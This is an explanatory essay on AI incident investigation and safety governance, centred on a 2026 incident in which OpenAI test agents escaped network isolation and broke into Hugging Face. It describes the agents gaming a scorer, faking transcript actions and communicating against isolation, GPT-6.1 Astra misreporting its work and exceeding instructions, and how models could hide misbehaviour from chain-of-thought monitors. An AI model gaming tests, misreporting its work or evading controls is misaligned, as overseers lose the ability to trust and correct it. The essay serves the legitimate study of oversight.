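In 2022, the US government set up the Cyber Safety Review Board within the Department of Homeland Security to try to apply parts of the NTSB's approach to cyberattacks. Its members were a mix of officials and private experts. According to Gizmodo's *Trump's DHS Guts Board Investigating Chinese Hacking Group Salt Typhoon*, its main reviews covered Log4Shell (a flaw in widely used software), the hacking group Lapsus$, and a 2023 break-in to email accounts run by Microsoft.

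In the Microsoft review, the board concluded that the company could have prevented the break-in and that its security culture was inadequate, which was unusually blunt criticism of a major government supplier. But the board had no subpoena power and relied on voluntary cooperation, which a company with more to hide might have refused.

On 20 January 2025, the department dismissed the members of all its advisory committees, including this board. In its memo, the department cited a commitment to "eliminating the misuse of resources", according to Computing's *Trump disbands Cyber Safety Review Board*. At the time, the board was investigating Salt Typhoon, a China-linked hacking campaign that had reached at least nine telecommunications companies, according to The Record's *Trump administration dismisses members of all DHS advisory panels, including CSRB*.

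Brookings' *Why dismantling the PCLOB and CSRB threatens privacy and national security* argues that the dismissals derailed the investigation. The dismissals may not have been aimed at the investigation, since they applied to every committee and members could reapply. But whatever the motive, an inquiry is fragile if a single memo can interrupt it. The CSRB was created by executive order, whereas a president could abolish the NTSB only if Congress changed the law.

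### The review of the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of several AI models running as agents, which carry out long tasks by themselves. The models got around controls meant to keep them off the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, notes that OpenAI learned it was responsible only when it asked for credentials to be revoked and found that they already had been.

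OpenAI then investigated itself with outside help. According to OpenAI (2026), the security firm CrowdStrike and other advisers helped check what the agents had done on the two companies' networks. OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risks, to assess how the agents had behaved.

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent six days at OpenAI on the work reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, and they are unusually open about their access and its limits. They took no payment but used about $400,000 of free credit for OpenAI's models. OpenAI set the dates they could cover, and they concentrated on 7 to 13 July.

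| What they had | What limited it |
|---|---|
| More than 70,000 messages and files that agents had exchanged | Agents had gained control of the storage system before OpenAI copied the data, so they could have altered some of it |
| About 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning | Most lacked a small part of the agent's activity, and about 7% contained actions that agents had faked, all on a small scale |
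| Conversations with nine OpenAI researchers | They had no direct access to OpenAI's systems and had to request data |
| Free use of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved | They could not run the main model involved, because OpenAI had deactivated it |

OpenAI at first gave the researchers only about 285 transcripts, which it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. When they pointed out gaps, OpenAI invited them back and supplied nearly 1,200 more, some of which overlapped with the first set. The researchers say this substantially deepened their understanding. OpenAI deserves credit for agreeing to provide more, but it could have refused, and the review would then have been much weaker.

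They also had far too much material to read, as many transcripts ran to millions of tokens (words or parts of words). They therefore relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse it, although about 5% of the agents in the incident ran on the same model. It made mistakes that they missed for some time, and its analysis often favoured the agent it was reading about. They found no sign that it had lied to them, but were not confident they would have noticed.

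Even so, the review produced useful findings. About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another had communicated, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Many had been given tasks that were impossible by mistake and were looking for a way to get a passing score anyway. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked. Checking for impossible tasks before a test therefore seems an easy precaution, though agents may find other reasons to cheat.

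Wijk and colleagues could not say whether anything would prevent the behaviour from recurring, because their agreement with OpenAI excluded how it had arisen in training, how well the safeguards worked and whether OpenAI's planned fixes were adequate. An air accident investigator with similar limits could describe how a plane crashed, but could not assess its design or the airline's response.

OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the reviewers' report. The reviewers state that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they note it. But they admit that their wish not to discourage companies from inviting outside investigators affected some of their judgments about drafting and redactions. They stand by their conclusions, and their openness about this pressure makes those conclusions more credible. Such pressure is hard to avoid when reviewers need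 the company's goodwill to get access.

OpenAI's 37-page report covered some of what they had to leave out. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI had missed or failed to act on several warnings. According to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*, the behaviour had emerged more than two months earlier, and OpenAI judged the incident to be as much a failure to align its models with its intentions as a failure to secure its systems. Several OpenAI researchers told Wijk and colleagues that the models had tended to set up unauthorised message boards since at least May. Some of the researchers may have recognised the pattern only afterwards, but a routine review of smaller incidents in May or June might have given OpenAI time to prevent the attack.

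In the same report, OpenAI (2026) set out changes including tighter network controls, regular security tests, closer monitoring of models' reasoning, changes to training and a central process for responding to incidents. OpenAI also concluded that safeguards it already used on its public products would have flagged the incident as unsafe. If so, it could have reduced the risk by using those existing safeguards.

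In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company would give outside evaluators more access, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*. OpenAI later dismissed two employees who had worked on the investigation. The company and the employees disagree about why.

METR wants future investigators to have much more access. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists METR's requests, which include running every model involved, reading complete transcripts, interviewing staff and searching the training data for similar incidents. A LessWrong commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* went further and wanted companies to allow the kind of access the NTSB has, or the law to require it after serious incidents.

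### New laws require companies to report some AI incidents

Legislators have mostly started with reporting, the first step. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act all impose reporting duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models.

| | California | New York | EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | In force since January 2026 | Due in January 2027 | In force since August 2025 |
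| Who receives reports | The state's Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The European Commission's AI Office |
| Deadline | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours after determining that an incident occurred | "Without undue delay" |
| Typical trigger | Loss of control of a model that causes death or injury | Broadly similar to California's | Death, or serious harm to health, property, the environment or critical infrastructure |

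New York's reporting deadline is much shorter than California's usual one. A quick report can help others protect themselves, but it may be incomplete. OpenAI's understanding of the Hugging Face incident, for example, was still changing weeks later. A short first notice followed by a fuller report would give others an early warning and leave time to investigate.

Which incidents developers must report may matter more than how quickly they must report them. The attack on Hugging Face apparently injured nobody, so most of California's definition would not cover it. The law also covers a model that deceives its developer to evade controls, but only if this materially increases the risk of a catastrophe, and lawyers could dispute whether it did. Near misses are even less likely to qualify, although ASRS exists because near misses can reveal a hazard before anyone dies.

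Reports under these laws also go to government offices rather than to a neutral party like NASA. A company that is unsure whether an event qualifies may prefer not to draw attention to it. The EU's AI Office has the most power to follow up, because it can demand documents and evaluate a model itself. None of the three laws creates a standing body that investigates each serious incident and publishes its findings.

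## What have safety teams at frontier AI companies achieved, and what has happened to them?

Safety teams at frontier AI companies have found faults that led to delayed or cancelled releases. The clearest case is GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI decided not to release in September 2026 after tests showed that the model misreported its work and went beyond its instructions. OpenAI was also under heavy legal and political pressure at the time, so its safety team probably deserves only part of the credit.

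OpenAI has closed or merged several safety teams since 2024, and it dismissed three safety researchers in autumn 2026. The company usually calls such changes reorganisation, while some former staff see them as signs that safety comes second to new products. Outsiders cannot tell how the changes affected the safety of the models.

### What the teams do before a release

Safety staff have work at each stage of a model's life, which OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) divides into research, internal deployment (use by the company's own staff) and external deployment (use by customers).

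During research, safety teams try to keep the model contained. Companies train frontier models partly by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and the training strengthens whatever behaviour earned a high score. The model works inside a sandbox, a computing environment cut off from other systems. After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI rebuilt its research systems so that frontier models train without live internet access, behind several layers of isolation.

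Alignment research aims to make a model do what its developers intend. In one method, called rule-based rewards, staff write a rule, for example that a reply must state which steps the model skipped. A second model scores each reply against the rule, and developers use the scores to train the first model. This is much cheaper than paying people to mark every reply, but the first model learns to write replies that score well, and the second may miss a well-disguised lie.

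Capability tests measure what a model can do, including things its developers don't want it to do. To test hacking skills, staff might give the model a copy of a company network and see whether it can break in. They compare the result with thresholds for stricter safeguards. A low score is hard to interpret, because the model may lack the skill or the testers may have failed to bring it out.

In attack testing, often called red teaming, people try to defeat the safeguards, for example by disguising a forbidden request as fiction or splitting it into innocent-looking parts. This finds only the attacks that the testers think of trying.

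Monitoring becomes more important once staff start using the model, because the model can then reach internal messages, code and infrastructure. Automatic monitors check the model's actions and often read its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works. This reasoning is useful only as long as it accurately reflects how the model chooses its actions. If training punishes a model for writing down a plan to cheat, the model may learn to cheat without writing down the plan.

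Safety staff also have to choose what to monitor. OpenAI said in August 2026 that it had concentrated on internal deployments and frontier training runs, which it considered the riskiest work. The agents that attacked Hugging Face, however, were taking a capability test. The choice may have been reasonable beforehand, but it seems to have left less monitoring for capability tests, where OpenAI turned out to need it.

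Before or at release, the company usually publishes a system card, which describes the tests and their results. For GPT-6 Astra, which began its release in September, OpenAI reported a simulation using more than 54,000 coding tasks from inside the company. Monitors flagged Astra for the more serious kinds of misbehaviour about half as often as they flagged its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

The comparison is useful because both models did the same kind of work. But if customers gave Astra twice as many tasks, the total number of serious incidents would stay about the same. The monitors also cannot flag misbehaviour they fail to recognise, so a model could score better by hiding its misbehaviour more effectively.

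### Why OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 as part of ChatGPT and its coding tool, Codex, but announced on 28 September that it had dropped the plan. According to *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026), the model was more deceptive in tests than its predecessor and sometimes described its actions inaccurately. It also tended to go beyond its authorised task without checking with the user.

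Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the Wall Street Journal that GPT-6.1 Astra "didn't quite meet the bar". Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests* describes a trade-off behind this. The new model was better at finishing long tasks, which earlier models had sometimes abandoned too soon. But a model that keeps working despite obstacles may also bypass a restriction, for instance by using an outside service when this is unsafe. OpenAI planned to investigate what had caused the decline in safety and use the underlying model in later work.

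OpenAI faced plenty of outside pressure to hold the model back. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures* notes that Florida's attorney general had asked a court to stop OpenAI from deploying new models without outside safety checks. A Senate subcommittee was about to hold a hearing on rogue AI agents. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* records that a coalition of state attorneys general also demanded answers about the July attack. If the model had been released and then caused harm, the test results would have been damaging evidence that OpenAI knew it exceeded its instructions.

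Commercial pressure mostly weighed against the decision. OpenAI's annual developer conference was about to start, and its rival Anthropic launched a new model on the day of the announcement. But few customers want a coding agent that lies about its work, so a manager who cared only about sales might also have hesitated.

OpenAI's next steps suggest that the test results mattered. OpenAI's *Safety* lists a system card for another model, GPT-6.1 Terra, published on 26 October, and includes GPT-6.1 Sol among the company's latest advances. If outside pressure were the whole explanation, it should have held those models back too. This isn't proof, because they may have attracted less scrutiny than the flagship. Most likely, the safety team's findings determined which model OpenAI held back, and outside pressure made those findings harder to ignore.

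### Pauses in training

OpenAI and Anthropic also paused some of their work in August and September 2026. These decisions are harder to credit to the safety teams, because most came after something had gone wrong.

| Decision | Safety concern | Outside pressure | Likely influence of safety staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI slows work on GPT-6 Astra, August | The model might have critical hacking skills | The Hugging Face attack weeks earlier | Fairly strong, because the concern was about what the model could do |
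| OpenAI pauses some frontier training for two weeks, summer | The attack had exposed weak isolation | Intense public attention to the attack | Unclear, since almost any management would have had to respond |
| Anthropic pauses higher-risk training, August | The risks of the training itself | Alarm across the industry | Unclear |
| OpenAI stops training and testing its most capable models for 11 days, September | A model in training had got round network controls | Lawsuits, and scrutiny of earlier incidents | Probably substantial, but the incident itself forced a response |
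| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra, September | Deception and exceeding instructions | Lawsuits and a Senate hearing | Strong |

OpenAI's decision to slow the release of Astra is the best example of a pause that safety staff may have prompted before an accident. Astra had not taken part in the Hugging Face attack. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested that this could be the first time a frontier AI company had committed to slowing the release of one of its models because of the model's hacking skills. A White House official said OpenAI had volunteered its plans to delay the release, which is some evidence that the government did not order the delay.

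OpenAI then required its strictest security for all work involving Astra. Much of that work stayed paused until staff could move it to better-protected systems, and they moved safety and alignment work first. This order was sensible because keeping everything paused equally would also have paused the tests needed to decide what could safely restart.

The two-week pause covered only certain frontier training. OpenAI then resumed smaller-scale work under stricter controls, held back some larger runs for longer, and restarted the large run it had paused on 28 August.

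*OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (Axios, 2026) reports that Anthropic at first argued it did not need a pause like OpenAI's, because its safeguards prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require one. By the end of August, however, Anthropic had paused some of its own higher-risk training. Either its safeguards were weaker than it had thought, or its staff, to their credit, found that some training needed more caution.

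Anthropic had promised to pause training if a model's abilities outgrew the company's ability to control them, but it weakened that promise in February 2026. It argued that a developer that pauses alone may fall behind less careful ones. That worry is reasonable, but it weakens a safety team's position, because a manager can answer almost any request to pause by pointing to a competitor.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on the day the company shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, proposes requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, this would be a safety case, which is a reasoned argument, backed by evidence, that the risks are acceptable. The aviation and nuclear power industries already use safety cases.

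With safety cases, the people who want a run would have to show that it is safe enough, instead of safety staff having to show that it is dangerous. But OpenAI calls full safety cases an aspiration and admits that they are harder to make rigorous for AI. If reviewers accept weak arguments, safety cases could become more safety paperwork.

### OpenAI's safety teams from 2023 to July 2026

In July 2023, OpenAI set up a Superalignment team to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, and the researcher Jan Leike led the team. OpenAI promised it 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then, for use over four years.

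This promise was smaller than it sounds because AI companies add computing power quickly. If a company starts with 100 units and triples its total every year, 20 units fall from 20% of the total to under 7% after one year and about 2% after two.

OpenAI's Superalignment team apparently never got the 20% of computing power it had been promised. Fortune, citing unnamed sources, reported in May 2024 that the team never came close to that share and that OpenAI repeatedly turned down its requests for chips. Sutskever and Leike left that month. Leike wrote publicly that the team had struggled for computing power and that safety had come second to products. OpenAI closed the team and said it was integrating the work more deeply into its other research. Both accounts could be true, but integration does not explain why the team had to struggle for resources OpenAI had publicly promised.

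Two smaller OpenAI teams closed later. The AGI Readiness team advised on whether OpenAI and the world were prepared for much more capable AI. It closed in October 2024, when its head, Miles Brundage, left to work more independently. He wrote that neither OpenAI nor any other frontier company was ready. In February 2026, OpenAI closed its Mission Alignment team, which had six or seven members, and described the closure as routine reorganisation.

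These closures are stronger evidence that OpenAI's safety teams were unstable than that the company did less safety work. The evidence for the latter is weak, since most of the people affected could continue their work elsewhere in the company. A team that is likely to close within two years will find it hard to run long research projects or to build up a memory of past failures, as petty officers do on aircraft carriers.

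In July 2026, OpenAI merged its safety and research organisations, and Johannes Heidecke, who had joined in 2021 and been head of safety systems since 2024, left. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*, cites a Wired report that the safety teams would now answer to Mia Glaese, the new vice-president of research and safety. Jain became interim head of safety systems. Stan counts this as the second time in less than two years that OpenAI had put its safety organisation under a research leader.

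The merger could help safety staff influence a model early, when changes are easier to make. It also means one executive has to weigh safety findings against research progress. The merger probably did not contribute much to the Hugging Face attack, although news of it broke in the same month. OpenAI's models had been setting up unauthorised message boards since at least May.

### Did OpenAI close its Preparedness team?

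OpenAI's Preparedness team assessed whether models could cause catastrophes, such as by helping someone make a biological weapon, and designed ways to limit those risks. In August 2026, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, repeated the claim for The Next Web and added that OpenAI called the change streamlining before it sold shares to the public. The next day, an OpenAI spokesperson said, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." The Next Web published the denial and conceded that it should have asked for comment first, but the Financial Times did not withdraw its report.

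Both sides accept that separate senior staff now lead the work on different risks, and they disagree mostly over whether this arrangement still counts as a team. According to OpenAI, the risks are cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI systems that improve themselves, and all the leaders report to Jain. Nobody appears to have lost their job.

Constantin raises a more important issue, which is that no single team now has the whole picture of the risks. One group might find a model fairly good at hacking, while another finds it fairly good at improving AI systems. Neither result may be alarming alone, but a model with both skills might break into a computer and use it to train a more capable successor. A similar interaction between parts that each worked as specified probably caused the loss of the Mars Polar Lander.

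OpenAI can reply that combining the findings is Jain's job. That could work well, and specialists may run better tests when they work closely with other specialists. But Jain is also responsible for the rest of the safety work, and would need enough time and staff to examine the combinations properly.

### Three dismissals

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, who all worked on safety or alignment. Korbak had been the main technical contact for METR, one of the outside groups that reviewed the Hugging Face attack.

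Their accounts of what they were told differ. Korbak wrote that OpenAI objected to how he had communicated with METR but gave him no details and put nothing in writing. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) quotes him as saying that "talking to METR was my job". He believes he was really fired for warning that the company was losing the ability to monitor what its agents were thinking. Balesni wrote that OpenAI accused him of speaking too much to outside safety groups and implied that he had leaked company secrets, which he denies. Scripps News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* reports that, according to the researchers' letter, he had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it.

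Wang wrote that OpenAI dismissed her for opening an executive's email. She said she had once needed access to the inbox for work and could not get the IT department to remove that access.

OpenAI denies that it fired the three safety researchers for raising safety concerns. In a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, its research leaders said an investigation had found clear violations of policy on sensitive information. They described a breach of trust that went beyond what the researchers had disclosed, but did not say what it was. OpenAI also told the US broadcaster NPR, whose story KJZZ republished, that all three had broken policies more than once and that the problem extended beyond their contact with an outside evaluator.

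Without access to the evidence, outsiders can't tell whether a company is protecting its secrets or punishing a critic. A company has legitimate reasons to protect its secrets, and privacy is a reason not to publish details about former employees, but an employer that wanted to punish critics could give the same explanation. An outside investigator who could see the evidence could tell the difference.

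Balesni and Korbak feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to end its work with METR, but that has not happened so far. In November, OpenAI named METR as one of four outside groups that would assess its models and safeguards, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. But NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that the access seemed much more restricted than Sam Altman had promised.

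Their other worry, that colleagues would become afraid to speak, doesn't depend on who is right. Safety staff who don't know exactly what the three did wrong may avoid any contact that could look similar, including contact the company wants them to have. OpenAI could reduce this effect by publishing examples of what staff may and may not share with outside assessors, without discussing individuals.

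### David Robinson's criticism

David Robinson, OpenAI's safety transparency lead, also left in autumn 2026, after more than three years. *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken* (Tom's Hardware) summarises the essay he then published in The Atlantic. He argued that OpenAI mainly fixes problems after they appear, and that this guarantees failures. He wanted AI companies to learn from experts in fields such as nuclear engineering and aviation, which use far more backups and planning. He cited the Hugging Face attack and a "kill switch" that had failed to stop a rogue agent.

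OpenAI defends gradual release as a way to learn. Altman and the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, have compared AI with cars, which society made safer through better roads, seat belts and traffic laws. The Los Angeles Times article *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) quotes their argument that the aim was never to stop people driving.

The comparison works best for small, recoverable failures. A developer can learn from a chatbot's bad cooking advice with little harm done. Robinson's main concern is an irreversible loss of control, which developers cannot learn to prevent by trial and error. Gradual release also would not have prevented the Hugging Face attack, because it happened during testing inside OpenAI.

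OpenAI has since improved its ability to stop its models. In November, it introduced Control Room, a system that can halt a research workload's output within 35 seconds of an order. The control is built into the computers that run the models, so each research project does not need its own off switch. Most of the delay may come before the order is given, however, as Asianet Newsable reports that OpenAI's upgraded monitoring aims to flag unusual behaviour within 15 minutes.

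Suppose 1,200 agents, about the number involved in July, each take one action every ten seconds, for a total of 120 actions a second. The table applies the formula for actions before a halt, leaving out the time people need to decide.

| Stage | Time | Actions taken |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring flags the behaviour | Up to 900 seconds | Up to 108,000 |
| Control Room stops the agents after the order | Up to 35 seconds | Up to 4,200 |

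Halving the detection time would prevent up to 54,000 actions, almost 13 times as many as an instant off switch would. So OpenAI's safety staff could probably do more good by improving detection or by setting limits that automatically block dangerous actions.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has made a criticism similar to Robinson's. On 16 November, he sued OpenAI, blaming the Hugging Face attack on a culture that put growth and rapid development ahead of safety. According to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, he also said the attack was only one of 80 known incidents. OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singled out the company over a problem that every major AI lab had identified.

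No court has yet tested these claims. The figure of 80 is also hard to interpret, because OpenAI has been searching its agents' past activity and notifying affected organisations. A company that searched less thoroughly would know of fewer incidents, even if its agents behaved worse. As with near-miss reports, the count can rise because the danger has grown or because safety staff have become better at finding incidents.

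### How do other companies compare?

In 2026, Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to work on security, reliability and privacy, giving up features they could have built for customers. Better security could help contain a dangerous model, but reliability work may involve little more than keeping a service running, and none of the three areas is alignment research.

Google DeepMind has kept a recognisable safety research group for several years. In 2024, its researchers described separate work on alignment and on tests for dangerous capabilities, and reported that their team had grown by 39% in 2023 and by a further 37% in the first part of 2024. This growth suggests commitment, but it is hard to judge how much without knowing the size of the team.

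Meta split up its Responsible AI team in late 2023 and moved most of its members to generative AI products. Like OpenAI, it presented this as a way to bring the work closer to development. xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a system card, and safety researchers at rival companies criticised it for that. xAI published one the following month. Outsiders could not tell from the delay alone whether xAI had skipped the tests or only put off publishing the results.

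Published headcounts are a poor basis for ranking these companies because people count staff so differently, as the table shows. The first row is an estimate by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, who told Fortune in 2024 that about half of the staff working on long-term risks had left.

| Company | Figure | Who it counts | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | A fall from about 30 to about 16 | Staff working on long-term risks from very capable AI | Staff working on misuse, security and current products |
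| OpenAI, February 2026 | 6 or 7 | Members of the Mission Alignment team | All other safety staff |
| Anthropic, 2026 | About 150 | Product engineers moved to security, reliability and privacy | Existing safety researchers |
| Google DeepMind, 2023–2024 | Growth of 39%, then 37% | Its AGI safety and alignment team | The number of people |

A common definition of safety staff would make headcounts easier to compare, but not fully comparable. A company that trains ten models a year needs more testers than one that trains two. The Superalignment team's experience suggests that twenty researchers with plenty of computing power may achieve more than fifty who struggle to get it. Useful figures would include the number of people who spend most of their time on each kind of safety work, the computing power they have and the number of models they must examine.

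### Would the companies have acted differently without safety teams?

A safety team's effect is hard to isolate because nobody has observed the same company with and without one at the same time. Comparing OpenAI before and after July 2026 does not solve this, because its models also became more capable, its security changed and public scrutiny grew. Comparisons between companies have similar problems. Anthropic's incidents, for example, could differ from OpenAI's because of its staff, its models or how hard it looked for them.

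The public record also gives a lopsided picture of the teams' work. Dismissals and attacks on other companies make the news, but outsiders will probably never hear about a fault that a safety researcher finds and an engineer fixes the next day. On the other hand, companies have reason to publicise the times they put safety first and to say less about warnings they rejected.

Safety work at these companies is not purely for show, because specific test results preceded a costly decision about GPT-6.1 Astra. But having a safety team does not ensure that a company acts on warning signs, since OpenAI had one throughout the months before the Hugging Face attack. The evidence is not enough to determine how much harm the teams prevent.

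Companies could collect better evidence fairly easily. Managers could record whether they intend to release each model before they read the safety team's findings. If they planned to release 20 models, but delayed four after reading the findings and fixed a serious fault in each, that would be good evidence that the team had changed four decisions. It would not show how many accidents the fixes had prevented, and managers could distort the results by recording plans they never meant to carry out. An outside assessor could check the plans against internal emails and launch schedules.

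## Should safety staff be separate from the teams they check?

Some safety staff should work alongside developers, but people outside the development team should set the safety staff's pay and decide whether a system is safe enough to run. The arguments for integration and for separation are both strong, but they mostly concern different tasks. Design advice is most useful when it comes early and from someone who knows the system well, whereas approval is more trustworthy from someone who gains nothing from the launch.

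Frontier AI companies have built only parts of such an arrangement. Most published safety policies give internal audit no role, and the outside evaluators who started work inside Anthropic in October 2026 are there because the company chose to let them in.

### Why put safety staff in the development team?

Safety staff who join a project at the start can influence decisions that are expensive to change later. With AI models, even a review before release may come too late. Apollo Research tests whether AI models secretly work against their developers. Its paper *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the behaviour behind the Hugging Face attack, because that behaviour arose much earlier in development. Apollo adds that some of the worst risks may arise when a company uses a model internally, long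 before release. Apollo was arguing for outside evaluators and wanted to do that work itself, but the same reasoning applies to a company's own staff.

Integrated staff also know more about the systems they check. For example, they will know if a model failed a hacking test because its tools kept crashing, whereas a reviewer who reads only the score may conclude that the model cannot hack. AI changes so quickly that a specialist who moves to a separate office may have outdated knowledge within a year or two.

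Developers who must find and fix their own hazards also have less excuse to treat safety as another department's job. They may admit a mistake more readily to a colleague than to an inspector. OpenAI moved towards integration when it merged its safety and research organisations in July 2026.

### Why keep them apart?

A safety engineer whose pay depends on the project's manager has good reason to keep quiet about problems. Even without that pressure, people who have spent a year building a model usually want it to pass its tests. Schuett (2023), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, points out that the people who develop a model often evaluate it too, and may play down worrying results without realising it.

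A separate budget, which NASA's shuttle safety staff lacked, protects safety work when a project runs late. Without one, a project manager can quietly move an engineer from safety work to something more urgent. A board can still cut a separate safety budget, but it has to do so deliberately.

A separate office can also see several projects at once. Suppose eight teams each notice a model trying once to get round a network restriction. Each team might reasonably dismiss its case as a glitch, but someone who read all eight reports would probably investigate.

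The cases for and against separation conflict most over knowledge, because the people who know a system best usually built it and have the most reason to defend it. Companies can reduce this problem by moving staff between building and checking, as long as nobody checks controls they recently helped design.

### One finding, three lines

Many companies combine integrated and separate staff through the three lines model, a way of dividing responsibility for risk. *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (Schuett, 2022) describes how an AI company could use it. The first line consists of the people who build the product, including line management. The second line consists of risk specialists, also part of management, who help and challenge the first line. The third line is internal audit, which checks the other two and reports to the board.

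In a hypothetical example, an engineer in the development team tests a half-trained model and finds that it breaks into a simulated company network in 10% of attempts. The company's policy requires stronger security once a model gives an attacker a 50% chance of getting in. The research lead, who is responsible for the risk, lets training continue because 10% is well below that threshold.

The engineer also sends the result to the risk function, where a specialist asks how many attempts a real attacker would have. If attempts are independent, an attacker who makes 20 has a chance of 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%, of getting in at least once. The specialist tells the research lead that the model is over the threshold and helps plan the extra security. If the research lead disagrees, the chief risk officer can take the matter to the chief executive and the board's risk committee.

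Internal audit's job is to find out whether the company would reliably catch a mistake about how dangerous a model is. It doesn't need to decide how dangerous this particular model is. The auditors go through the last 30 capability findings. In 12 of them, teams reported only the success rate for a single attempt, and the risk function questioned only five of those 12. The auditors report this to the board's audit committee, and the chief executive cannot stop them.

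The chief risk officer has now told the board how dangerous the model is, and the head of internal audit has told it how far to trust the company's estimates. The board can order new tests for the seven missed cases, delay a release or, in an extreme case, replace the chief executive. The directors would probably not have found the error themselves, because those from outside the company work part-time and rely heavily on what executives tell them.

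The arrangement can fail at any of these points. If the engineer had never passed on the 10% result, the specialist would have had nothing to question. Schuett reports a similar criticism of the model, that risk specialists may not realise they see only what the first line chooses to show them. Critics also say that several layers of checking create a false sense of security, because staff in each layer can assume another layer has dealt with the problem.

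AI safety teams don't fit neatly into the three lines model. Schuett says that technical safety, ethics and policy teams rarely see themselves as responsible for risk management, and generally advises against making them the second line. A team that designs a safeguard is doing first-line work, so someone else should judge whether the safeguard is good enough.

The model's popularity is also much better established than its effectiveness. In a 2015 survey of internal auditors in 166 countries, 75% said that their organisation followed it. But Schuett found no high-quality studies of whether it reduces risk. There was some evidence for internal audit alone. In a survey of 37 heads of audit at multinational companies in Germany, for example, managers of audited units perceived a greater fall in risk than managers of unaudited ones. This is weak evidence, because an audit can make managers perceive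 less risk without reducing it.

### Would internal audit help an AI company?

Schuett argues that auditors would help, mainly because frontier AI companies did not seem to have anyone whose job was to check whether their risk management worked. Auditors could examine how a company chooses which capabilities to test for, since it can miss dangerous capabilities that it doesn't test for. They could also check whether the company keeps its safety promises. Several companies had promised to pause if their safeguards were inadequate, but a pause is so expensive that the people involved have a strong incentive to decide that the safeguards are adequate.

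Internal audit would also help directors who depend on executives for information. When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in 2023, some directors reportedly felt he had withheld important information from them. Schuett urges caution about these reports and does not claim that internal audit would have changed the outcome.

He also suggests that auditors could hear concerns from staff who fear retaliation. The auditors work for the company but not for its managers, so staff could tell them about a dangerous model without giving secrets to outsiders. Such a channel seems more valuable after OpenAI's dismissals in autumn 2026, which two of the dismissed researchers linked to their contact with outside evaluators. It could not have replaced that contact, but it might have given them somewhere safer to take a complaint.

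Schuett acknowledges that auditors annoy people and slow them down. OpenAI spent six months on safety work before it released GPT-4, and he thinks auditors would plausibly have found flaws in its risk assessment, which could have delayed the release by weeks or months. He considers such a delay good for society and possibly for the company, but a manager trying to release a model before a competitor does may disagree.

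Executives can also capture auditors who are formally independent by gaining informal influence over them. To address this, Schuett proposes having outside auditors as well.

Schuett's last concern, that the benefits depend on skilled auditors, may be the most serious. Few people know both AI and auditing, and an auditor who did not understand capability tests would have accepted the 10% figure in the example. Schuett suggests training some auditors in AI and some AI governance specialists in auditing. He thinks the benefits outweigh the drawbacks, which is plausible, but he could not test this against any AI company's experience.

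### How to set up internal audit

*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) compares the practical options for what to audit, who should do it, how often, and how much the auditors should see.

| Choice | Options | Main trade-off |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | The models, the systems around them, or the way the company makes decisions | Audits of models give the most direct evidence of danger, but cost a lot and go out of date fastest |
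| Sourcing | Employees, an outside firm, or an internal head of audit who brings in outside specialists | Employees know the company and can protect its secrets, but outsiders look more independent |
| Frequency | Yearly, every few months, after an incident, or continuous automatic checks | Frequent audits stay current but take up developers' time |
| Access | Policies, detailed procedures, interviews and incident records, or technical data such as model weights | More access gives better evidence but increases the risk of a leak |

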